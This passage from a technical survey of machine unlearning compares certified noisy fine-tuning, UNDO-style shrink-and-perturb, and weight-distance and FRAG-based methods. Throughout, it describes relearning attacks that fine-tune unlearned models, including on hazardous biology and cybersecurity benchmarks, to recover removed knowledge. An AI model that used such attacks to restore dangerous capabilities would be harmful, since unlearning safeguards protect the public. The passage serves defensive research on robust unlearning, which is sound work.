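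One of UNDO's developers replied that success would depend on how broad the capability is and how widely it is distributed across the weights. These usually go together but can differ. A single fact is narrow, and interpretability research suggests that a network often stores it in a few places. Deception is broad, because a model has to work out what is true, what else would be plausible, what the other person believes and how to influence that belief. Harmful capabilities may also share many internal features with harmless ones. The developer expected unlearning to become practically impossible past some threshold of breadth and distribution.

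RELOAD's results fit this view loosely, since it worked for two invented authors but could not repair the model after removing ten or twenty. GRIN's results complicate it. Facts about invented authors are about as narrow as a target can be, but the weights GRIN selected for them were spread fairly evenly over all the layers, with more in the feed-forward parts. Some of that spread is unavoidable when a method selects at least a fifth of the network.

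Targeting would also require scoring the weights on the original model, as GRIN does, even though UNDO adds its noise after unlearning. In the toy model, unlearning leaves $b$ with a gradient of zero, so a developer who waited until then to score the weights and targeted those with the largest gradients would damage $a$ and leave the knowledge in $b$ intact.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of UNDO with targeted noise, at 1% of the pretraining compute or any other amount. Sondej and Yang's selective method changes how unlearning updates the weights, but does not reset them or add noise to them. The bilingual model would be a convenient place to start. One copy would get noise in its highest-scoring weights, a second in its lowest-scoring weights, and a third in a random selection of the same size. All three would then go through the same repair and the same 500-step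 attack.

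## Noise and retraining with a formal guarantee

The methods described so far have no formal guarantee. Researchers test them by attacking the unlearned model, and a better attack might recover more. *Certified unlearning* puts a mathematical bound on what any attack could recover. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, says the usual way to get such a bound for neural networks is noisy fine-tuning. Like UNDO, this method shrinks the weights, adds noise and retrains the model, but the amount of noise is derived from a proof. The goal is record deletion, and the experiments use small image classifiers.

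### What (ε, δ)-unlearning means

Let $U$ be a model's weights after unlearning, and $R$ the weights of a reference model that never used the deleted records. Both are random, because training and noise involve chance. The unlearning is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $O$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[U \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in O] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in O] + \delta.$$

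The set $O$ can represent any test of the weights, since it can contain all weights that test positive and no others. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, a test that is positive for 1% of reference models is positive for at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones. At $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, the two kinds of model are statistically identical. A proof covers every possible test, whereas the organizers of the 2023 competition could only estimate $\varepsilon$ from the cutoffs they tried.

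A relearning attack is also such a test. An attacker fine-tunes the weights on the deleted records and checks whether the model learns them within, say, 100 steps. If 1% of reference models learn the records that quickly, at most 2.7% of unlearned models do. Resistance to relearning therefore follows from the definition and doesn't need to be measured separately.

The definition does not require the model to be any good. Replacing all the weights with random values would satisfy it perfectly.

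It also does not specify the reference model. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) use a model trained without the deleted records and then put through the same clipping and noise as the unlearned one. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, call this a weaker guarantee because it does not show that the unlearned model is close to an ordinary retrained one. The weakness concerns quality more than privacy. The reference model has still never used the deleted records, but the noise may have ruined both models equally.

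### Adding all the noise at once

The simplest certified method treats the weights as one long vector, clips it and adds random noise. Clipping to a radius $C_0$ leaves a vector shorter than $C_0$ alone and scales a longer one down to that length. Any two clipped models are then at most $2C_0$ apart, however different they were before. A classical result from differential privacy, the theory of hiding one person's data in a statistic, gives an amount of Gaussian noise per weight that is enough to hide that distance:

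$$\sigma = \frac{2C_0\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $C_0 = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$,

$$\sigma = \frac{2\sqrt{2 \times 11.74}}{0.5} \approx 19.4.$$

In a network with 20,000 weights, a weight vector of length 1 has weights of about 0.007 each, so the noise is roughly 2,700 times as large as the weights and nothing useful remains. A smaller clipping radius does not help, because it shrinks the weights and the noise together. The ratio grows with the size of the network, and with 100 million weights the noise would be about 194,000 times as large as a typical weight. UNDO adds noise that is smaller than the weights it perturbs, but it has no certificate.

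### Spreading the noise over many steps

Koloskova and colleagues instead add noise during fine-tuning on the retain set. After clipping the original weights, they repeat the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\big(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda x_t\big) + \xi_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient on retained data, clipped to length $C_1$, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The term $\lambda x_t$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

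Comparing two runs shows why this strengthens the guarantee. One starts from the original model and the other from a model trained without the deleted records. Neither run uses those records, so the only trace of them is the distance between the two sets of weights. Gradient clipping lets each step add at most $2\gamma C_1$ to that distance, and weight decay multiplies the distance by $1 - \gamma\lambda$. The noise then hides part of the remaining distance.

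Hiding a distance $a$ behind noise of size $\sigma$ incurs a privacy loss proportional to $a^2/\sigma^2$. If the runs start 2 apart, and we ignore gradients and weight decay, hiding the whole distance in one step gives a loss of $4/\sigma^2$. Four steps that each hide 0.5 give a total of $4 \times 0.25/\sigma^2 = 1/\sigma^2$, so each step needs only half as much noise for the same guarantee. The total noise variance is the same either way, but with four steps the model can train between them.

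Without weight decay, the noise that suffices for $T$ steps is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\gamma T\big)^2,$$

which is smallest at $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$. With $C_0 = 1$, $C_1 = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, the best number of steps is 100, and the earlier $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ then call for noise of about 4.1 per weight at each step instead of 19.4 once. Beyond 100 steps the noise has to grow again, because every extra gradient may push the two runs further apart.

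A second version clips the weights themselves to a radius $C_2$ before adding noise at each step. Each step then multiplies $\delta$ by a fixed factor below 1. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and the noise per weight is twice the clipping radius, the factor is about 0.127. $\delta$ starts at 1, which gives no guarantee, and falls to about 0.000004 after six steps.

### Small networks and modest savings

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on a network with about 4,000 weights that reads handwritten digits and one with 20,000 weights that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. They used a random tenth of the data as the forget set and set $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. Fewer than 100 noisy steps were enough for the certificate, and the rest of the compute went into ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. The table gives the number of passes over the data each method needed on CIFAR-10.

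| Accuracy to reach | Retraining from scratch | All noise at once | Noisy steps, clipped gradients | Noisy steps, clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving falls from as much as half at 30% accuracy to about a fifth at 50%, which is a poor score on a task where ordinary classifiers exceed 90%. Koloskova and colleagues accept that full retraining may be better for anyone with enough compute.

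They also tried a stronger classifier, a ResNet-18 whose early layers had been trained on public photographs. They froze those layers and applied unlearning only to a small three-layer network on top. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen layers, unlike EU-k's, were never trained on the deleted data. This classifier reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine passes, about 10% faster than retraining the top layers. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

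### Does anything of the old model survive?

In one run on CIFAR-10, thirty noisy steps destroyed the classifier's accuracy, but after about one pass of fine-tuning, the classifier was more accurate than a network being retrained from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the noise had not completely erased the earlier training.

The paper's settings make this hard to believe. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 50$, weight decay halves every weight at each step, so after thirty steps less than a billionth of each original weight remains. The clipped gradients can move the weight vector by at most 0.1 per step, while the noise added at each step has a typical length of about 35. After thirty steps, the network is therefore almost entirely noise. Adding all the noise at once also beat retraining, even though the noise in most of those runs was over a thousand times as large as the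 clipped weights. The faster learning may come from the scale of the random starting weights, or from some other difference in training.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general argument that points the same way. Because clipping prepares for the worst case, the proof holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. If "failure" means ending below some target accuracy, then

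$$\Pr[\text{failure from random weights}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{failure from the trained model}] + 2\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a procedure that fails 10% of the time from the trained model fails at most about 27% of the time from random weights. So if noisy fine-tuning quickly reaches good accuracy from the trained model, it must usually do so from random weights too, which makes it a faster way to train from scratch. Noisy fine-tuning therefore cannot reuse the old model's knowledge if this kind of certificate must hold for every possible old model.

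This is the trade-off between compute and robustness that Lee and colleagues measured in UNDO, in its most extreme form.

### Measuring the distance instead of assuming the worst

Noisy fine-tuning did even worse on a larger network. When Dolgova and Stich applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Those steps covered less than half a pass over the data, which is a short time to recover, but the problem does grow with the network. Noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, while clipping holds the useful gradient to a fixed length. Dolgova and Stich also prove that this method of proof requires a minimum level of noise per step, however many steps there are, though a different proof might allow less.

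They make two changes. The first divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. With ten equal blocks, the noise vector at each step is about a third as long as one covering all the weights, although every block eventually receives noise.

The second change replaces the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. The estimate is a high value from the distances measured between the two models in each of ten pairs. Both models in a pair were trained from the same starting weights and in the same data order, but one was trained without the deleted data. The argument about random weights no longer applies, because the proof doesn't have to cover them. But the certificate now depends on an estimate, and a developer has to repeat the measurement when the kind of deletion changes.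 For a large model, training ten pairs would take far more compute than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

After unlearning one class of CIFAR-10 with both changes, a ResNet-18 classifier labeled none of the deleted photographs correctly and scored 83.4% on the test set, compared with 86.1% for a retrained classifier. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes and retraining took 46, though the unlearning time presumably excludes the runs for the estimate.

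### Training with noise from the start

*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise during the original training as well. Each step follows the gradient on the whole dataset, adds Gaussian noise and pulls the weights back inside a ball of fixed radius. After enough steps, the probability distribution of the weights settles to one that depends on the dataset but not on the starting point. Deleting a record changes that distribution slightly. To unlearn the record, the developer continues the same noisy training without it, which moves the distribution of the weights towards the new one.

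Chien and colleagues measure the remaining gap with the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence with an adjustable order $\alpha$ (unrelated to UNDO's $\alpha$). After $K$ steps it is at most

$$\varepsilon_K \le \varepsilon_0\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} R_k\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the gap at the start and every $R_k$ is positive. If each step closes 1% of the gap, reducing it from 100 to 1 takes about 460 steps. A standard conversion, which Hsu and colleagues also describe, adds $\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha - 1)$ to get the ordinary $\varepsilon$. At order 24 and $\delta = 0.00001$, a divergence of 0.5 becomes an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.

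The experiments use logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. To forget one training image, unlearning needed one step to reach about the same accuracy as retraining, which ran for 10,000 steps. To forget 100 images at $\varepsilon = 1$, it needed up to about 2,500 steps. The comparison somewhat overstates unlearning's advantage, because the 10,000 steps were chosen to ensure that every method converged, and retraining began from weights centered on 1,000, presumably far from any good solution.

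Logistic regression has a *convex* loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so runs on similar data end up close together. The loss of a neural network has many valleys. The theorem covers such losses if they are smooth enough, but the guaranteed progress per step becomes minute. One factor in the bound is

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{4(r + \eta M)^2}{2\eta\sigma^2}\Big),$$

with $r$ the radius of the ball, $\eta$ the step size and $M$ the largest possible gradient. If $r = 1$, $\eta\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and $\eta M$ is negligible, this is $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$, and the number of steps needed for the guarantee grows in proportion. Chien and colleagues say themselves that the bound is too loose to use in practice. *WARP* (2025), which tests this kind of noise as a defense for deep image classifiers, treats the calculated $\varepsilon$ purely as a noise level, because the conditions of the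 proof do not hold there.

### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Another way to avoid starting from the final weights is to return to a version of the model saved earlier in training. Mu and Klabjan go back $K$ steps, train for $K$ steps on the retain set and add noise once at the end. This always takes fewer steps than retraining. Their guarantee compares the result with a model retrained from scratch, apart from the final noise.

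Experiments without noise compared rewinding with the common practice of continuing training from the final weights. On hospital records, continued training moved the model away from the retrained one and even improved its performance on the deleted records. On photographs of faces, it hardly moved the model. In both cases, rewinding lowered performance on the deleted data and left performance on other data unchanged.

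The certificate is another matter. For a neural network, the bound on the distance between the rewound and retrained models is

$$\Sigma = \frac{2Gm}{nL}\Big((1+\eta L)^T - (1+\eta L)^K\Big),$$

where $m$ of the $n$ records are deleted, $G$ limits the gradient, $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes, and $T$ is the number of steps in the original training. Take $G = L = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$, 1% of the records deleted and $T = 1{,}000$. Repeating 900 of the 1,000 steps still leaves a bound of about 264. The noise formula then divides by $\delta$, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$ it asks for noise of more than 100 million per weight.

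### Listed records and large models

The largest network in these experiments is ResNet-18, which in its standard form has about 11 million weights, a ninth as many as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. Koloskova and colleagues expect larger models to be harder because the noise affects every weight. With the same amount of noise per weight, the noise vector for a model of 2 billion weights, like Gemma-2-2B, is over 300 times as long as the one for their CIFAR-10 network. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adds that noisy fine-tuning is useful only if it takes far fewer steps than training did, and a language model damaged this badly would probably need most of its training again.

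Even a practical certificate would cover only the records listed for deletion, not a capability that the model can also learn from the retained data. Suppose a developer deletes 500 virology papers with a perfect certificate, but the retained textbooks explain the same methods. The reference model learns the methods from the textbooks, so the certificate remains valid even if the unlearned model retains them. Koloskova and colleagues treat the removal of topics from language models as a separate problem. To certify that a capability is gone, the developer would first have to find every document that teaches it, as data filtering also requires.

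## Does distance from the original weights make forgetting last?

UNDO, EU-k and certified noisy fine-tuning all move a model's weights far from their trained values. All three are based on the premise that an unlearned model relearns quickly because its weights are still close to the original ones. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence of this in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain for comparison.

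### Forgotten photographs that come back

The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and then made to forget 500 photographs, either all airplanes or a mix from every class. The photographs were deliberately unusual, because a network retrained without 500 ordinary airplanes still recognizes nearly all of them, so a relearning attack has nothing to restore. A network retrained without the unusual airplanes classified fewer than half of them correctly.

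The attack fine-tuned each unlearned network for ten passes over the retain set, mixed with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten photographs. The test was accuracy on the forgotten photographs that the attack had not used. SCRUB had lowered this accuracy to around 50%, and fine-tuning on retained photographs alone brought it back to nearly 100%. The same happened to networks unlearned with random labels or with circuit breakers, a method that pushes the network's internal representations of forgotten images away from their original direction. The retrained network's accuracy hardly changed. A simple membership inference attack did not reveal that SCRUB's forgetting could be reversed, since it was right only 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB network.

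One possible explanation is that the original weights fit the retain set very well, and a lightly unlearned network is still near them. Fine-tuning on the retain set may then pull the network back to its old weights, which also encode the forgotten photographs. The attack worked somewhat less well when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with photographs the network had never seen, which is consistent with this explanation.

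They compared the networks using two measures. One is the L2 distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$,

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k (\theta_{u,k} - \theta_{0,k})^2}.$$

The other, *linear mode connectivity*, checks whether accuracy collapses along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Accuracy collapsed between the original and the retrained network, but not between the original and the SCRUB network. Networks that had moved farther from the original weights generally resisted the attack better, and distance predicted resistance more reliably than connectivity did.

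### Training a network to move away

Siddiqui and colleagues then designed three methods to separate the unlearned network from the original.

- *Weight Distortion* adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. In ResNet-18's largest layers, the noise is about the size of a freshly initialized weight under a common recipe.
- *Weight Dist Reg* adds a reward for distance to the loss, which becomes $L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert_2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward.
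- *Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning* (CBFT) keeps the loss low on the retain set while raising it at the midpoint between the old and new weights.

The table compares Weight Distortion with catastrophic forgetting, which here means fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay. The attack used no forgotten photographs.

| Method and passes of unlearning | Forgotten photographs recognized before the attack | Forgotten photographs recognized after the attack | Test accuracy after the attack |
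|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion, 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion, 10 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 89.9% |
| Weight Distortion, 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

After one pass of repair, Weight Distortion resisted the attack better than catastrophic forgetting did after a hundred. Those hundred passes took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor, almost as long as the roughly 3 hours needed to train the original network. But the distorted network still recovered 18 points from retained photographs alone, while the retrained network recovered almost nothing. Weight Distortion also lowered test accuracy by three or four points, and the most resistant methods generally had the lowest test accuracy.

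Applying the distance reward as a second stage, after SCRUB or circuit breakers, also made those networks considerably more resistant. Tampering Attack Resistance, which was designed for language models and simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, added no resistance.

The evidence has some weak points. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment once. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable on ResNet-34, a larger network, which they attribute to settings carried over from the smaller one. On Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, Weight Dist Reg had barely forgotten anything before the attack. It still recognized 84.4% of the photographs it was meant to forget, compared with 67.5% for the retrained network, and the attack lowered its score to 73.9%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 77 photographs, so the drop amounts to about eight photographs.

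If models whose weights move farther from the originals are also more resistant to relearning, moving far enough may be sufficient for lasting forgetting, or it may be necessary. Alternatively, whatever removes the knowledge may also move the weights far, without the distance itself making the forgetting last.

### Is a large change enough?

Distance from the original weights can't be enough in general to make forgetting last, because a network's weights can move a long way without changing what it does. Take a network with two hidden units, one with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 5, and the other with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 0.2. For positive $x$, the output is $(1 \times 5 + 3 \times 0.2)x = 5.6x$. Swapping the two units leaves the output unchanged for every $x$, and the swapped network relearns at exactly the same speed, because every training step is the same with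 the units in the other order. Yet the swap moves the weights by 7.35, farther than the 5.92 it would take to set them all to zero.

Two networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights usually end up with weights that are far apart, even though both have learned the photographs.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested a large but untargeted change to Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available language model, by adding random noise to the weights of its feed-forward layers without any unlearning. The noise moved the weights a distance of 404, similar to the 443 their own unlearning method moved them. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. One pass of fine-tuning on retain data then lowered it to 53.5%, so the model still kept 86% of its original lead over random guessing.

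Weight Distortion also adds noise and then trains on a retain set, and it worked on photographs. The noise here had a standard deviation of 0.004, a fifth of that in Weight Distortion, so the two results don't directly conflict. Another likely reason for the difference is that a retain set of ordinary photographs teaches a network little about an unusual airplane, whereas cybersecurity overlaps with much else that a language model has to learn.

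Chen and colleagues argue that lasting forgetting depends on *which* weights move. Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), uses the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of that input on forget and retain text. The weight's importance to each is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

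where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $D_{ij}$ for the squared change that unlearning made to the weight,

$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

The cosine measures how closely two patterns match, regardless of their magnitude. FRAG is high when the largest changes fall on weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text.

A model with two weights shows why placement could matter. Both weights start at 1, and the output is the sum of each input times its weight. Forget text supplies the inputs 2 and 1, and retain text supplies 1 and 2, so the output is 3 on both. Two different updates move the weights by the same distance:

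| | Reduce only the first weight | Reduce both weights equally |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | 0 and 1 | 0.29 and 0.29 |
| Distance moved | 1 | 1 |
| FRAG | 0.73 | 0 |
| Output on forget text after unlearning | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Output on forget text after a retain-only attack | 1.80 | 2.58 |

The attack trains the model on retain text until its output for that text is 3 again. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so the attack changes the first weight half as much as the second. The even update looks slightly better before the attack, but the attack undoes most of it, because repairing the greater damage on the retain text also restores the forget output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this protection weakens if the attacker also has forget text, so they tested FRAG against an attack that uses both kinds of text.

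They unlearned TOFU's fictional authors from two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using five methods and three sizes of forget set. After the attack, they measured the rise in *extraction strength*. A strength of 0.8 means the model can complete an answer given its first fifth. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and that rise, which would be −1 for a perfect predictor of resistance and 0 for a useless one.

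| Unlearned models | L2 distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both sizes | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Both sizes, without the researchers' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRAG predicted resistance much better than distance did, even when the method built on the same principle was excluded. It took 25 seconds to compute for the smaller model, compared with about half an hour for the shortest attack. But when Chen and colleagues replaced its importance measure with one based on squared gradients, the correlation on the smaller model changed from −0.92 to +0.57, which has the wrong sign. Linear mode connectivity did not help predict resistance, because accuracy did not collapse along the line between the two sets of weights for most methods, resistant or not.

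Their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets a small share of the feed-forward weights to zero, choosing those that matter more for forget text. At nearly equal distances of about 121, extraction strength rose by 0.049 after FRP and by 0.144 after an older pruning method. Distance can't explain this threefold gap, but FRP had also damaged the model more, leaving a general score of 0.37 compared with 0.50. In a separate comparison with RMU at equal general scores, FRP still did better by a factor of two to five.

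But distance may still matter. Both pruning methods moved the weights by roughly 80 to 190, while the gradient-based methods moved them by at most 3. So every well-placed change in the TOFU comparison was also large, and FRAG barely distinguishes the gradient-based methods from one another.

FRP also delays relearning more than it prevents it. After one pass of the strongest attack, extraction strength was 0.12 for FRP and 0.46 for RMU. After ten passes, it was 0.75 for FRP and 1.00 for RMU, compared with 0.37 for a model retrained without the authors. FRP also caused a large drop in Qwen's MMLU accuracy, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

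### Is a large change necessary?

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) report in *RepSelect* that selective changes to the existing weights can make forgetting last, which suggests that the weights don't have to move far. Like Xiao and colleagues, they steer the update away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the top 50 directions for biology forget text also held 36% of the variance on retain text. In a simulated attack, 34% of the measured change to the weights fell in those 50 directions. Ordinary unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their changes there, which fits Xiao and colleagues' account of relearning.

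RepSelect works in four steps:

1. It trains a small set of added weights on the forget set for one pass, so that the unwanted behavior is active when the method looks for it.
2. It runs through the forget set once and adds up the gradients for raising the loss, without changing the model.
3. It finds the strongest directions in those gradients, 512 by default for each feed-forward module, and weakens them.
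4. It applies the result as a single update and discards the added weights.

In the third step, each direction keeps a share $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$ of its strength, where $\lambda_i$ is the direction's singular value and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 singular values. If there were only three directions, with singular values of 100, 10 and 1, they would keep 1%, 10% and 100% of their strength. After this filtering, only about 6% of the update fell in the top 50 directions.

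Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models with between 8 and 16 billion parameters. The targets for unlearning were hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about real people, flattery, and a willingness to help with animal abuse. The attacker fine-tuned for ten passes on examples similar to the test questions but not including them, and the researchers counted the attacker's best result. After the attack, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best other method. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did no better than one who used ordinary fine-tuning.

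A drop 40 times as large can still be small. If an answer's original probability is 0.50, and the attack brings it back to 0.499 after another method and 0.46 after RepSelect, RepSelect's drop is 40 times as large, but nearly all the knowledge is back. Every method also had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a KL divergence of 0.01. On hazardous biology, the other methods removed little knowledge within that limit, so the attack had little to restore. The animal abuse test is more convincing because the other methods had as much effect as RepSelect before the attack, and relearning completely reversed it. That test also targets a tendency, and O'Brien and colleagues doubted that data filtering would work on tendencies.

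With RepSelect, MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of the original, and a run took 5 to 20 minutes. Sondej and colleagues contrast this with a median of five hours to tune one of the other methods, but that covers thirty trials of about ten minutes each, so RepSelect saves time mainly by needing less tuning.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method behind Xiao and colleagues' earlier cybersecurity result, avoids the same directions by changing the unlearning loss. It takes the average activation on forget text and the strongest directions of variation around it, and removes them from each activation $h$ before computing the loss:

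$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k,$$

where $v_0$ is the direction of the average and the other $v_k$ are the strongest directions. If an activation is (10, 1) and the first coordinate is the dominant direction, the loss uses only (0, 1). This adds little computation, since it needs only the activations on the forget set and an approximate decomposition of them before unlearning starts.

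However, most of the resistance came from CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that filters dominant directions out of the gradients. The table shows what each component contributed when Xiao and colleagues added it to MLP Breaking, the gentler alternative to RMU in their experiment.

| Method | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after the attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | | 65.1% |
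| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU alone lowered the score after the attack by less than 4 points, while CIR alone lowered it by more than 18 and almost eliminated the damage to MMLU. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the score by another 5.6 points. The theory predicts slow recovery along the minor directions, so a longer attack might restore more. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery would be difficult even with a very long attack, because the gradients from different examples tend to cancel along those directions.

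RepSelect and MCU are the best evidence that lasting forgetting doesn't require rebuilding a large part of the network. But they don't prove that a small distance from the original weights is enough, because limiting how much the outputs change on Wikipedia text does not limit how far the weights move, as the network with the swapped units shows. It would help to know each method's L2 distance alongside its result under attack.

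They also do not show that selective updates can replace UNDO, because neither paper included UNDO as a baseline. Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with GradDiff, RMU, UNDIAL, negative preference optimization and a simplified version of it, and separately with SAM. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU's base methods with SAM and CIR. The attacks also differ. In biology, RepSelect's attacker had only 282 short texts, far less data than Lee and colleagues gave theirs.

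### Distance as a by-product

Distance may be correlated with lasting forgetting because many methods that remove knowledge damage the network and then repair only part of it. Weight Distortion adds noise that damages what the network learned about every photograph, then trains only on the retain set, which restores what it learned about some of them. The weights end up far from where they started, but the forgetting may last because the repair is selective. If the repair also included the forget set, the weights could end up just as far away without the network forgetting those photographs.

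A method from 2026 makes the connection with UNDO explicit. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how slowly a model relearns by adding up its remaining error over $K$ steps of relearning:

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big(E_t - E^{*}\big),$$

where $E_t$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps and $E^{*}$ the error of a fully trained model. Suppose that $E^{*}$ is 0.1. A model whose error falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.3. A model whose error falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 scores 2.3, even though both started at the same error.

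Their unlearning method does perturb the weights, and it does so at every step:

$$\theta_t = a\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{random}} - \eta\,g_{\text{retain}} + c\,\eta\,g_{\text{forget}}.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{random}}$ is a fresh set of random weights, $a$ lies between 0 and 1, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c$ sets the strength of gradient ascent on the forget set. The first two terms are shrink-and-perturb, with $a$ in place of UNDO's $1 - \alpha$. If $a$ were 0.999, a thousand steps of shrinking alone would reduce the old weights to 37% of their size. The repair uses the retain data directly, without a teacher.

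Tran and Woo report better results than existing methods on image classification and image generation, by the usual measures and by their own. Their method combines shrinking and noise with gradient ascent, so these results are weak evidence about distance. For bowl-shaped losses, their theory gives an upper limit on the delay in relearning. They designed the method to raise that limit, which allows a longer delay but doesn't guarantee one. A longer delay isn't always better, since a method like SCRUB can make a model relearn more slowly than one that never had the data.

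Lee and colleagues' experiments also suggest that distance isn't the whole explanation. The student that started from the reference model's weights and learned to copy the oracle had presumably moved much farther during its long training than a briefly unlearned model, yet it still relearned quickly. UNDO also had to shrink the weights much more to slow the relearning of multiplication than of Korean. If only distance mattered, the amount of shrinking needed would probably be more similar for the two.

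Still, more damage did bring more robustness within each setting, so distance may contribute. The sweep can't isolate its effect, because a larger $\alpha$ also means a longer repair. A more direct test would give several UNDO students the same damage and distillation text, but penalize some for ending up far from the original weights and reward others for it. If they all matched the teacher equally well and the more distant ones still relearned Korean more slowly, that would be much stronger evidence that distance itself is a cause.
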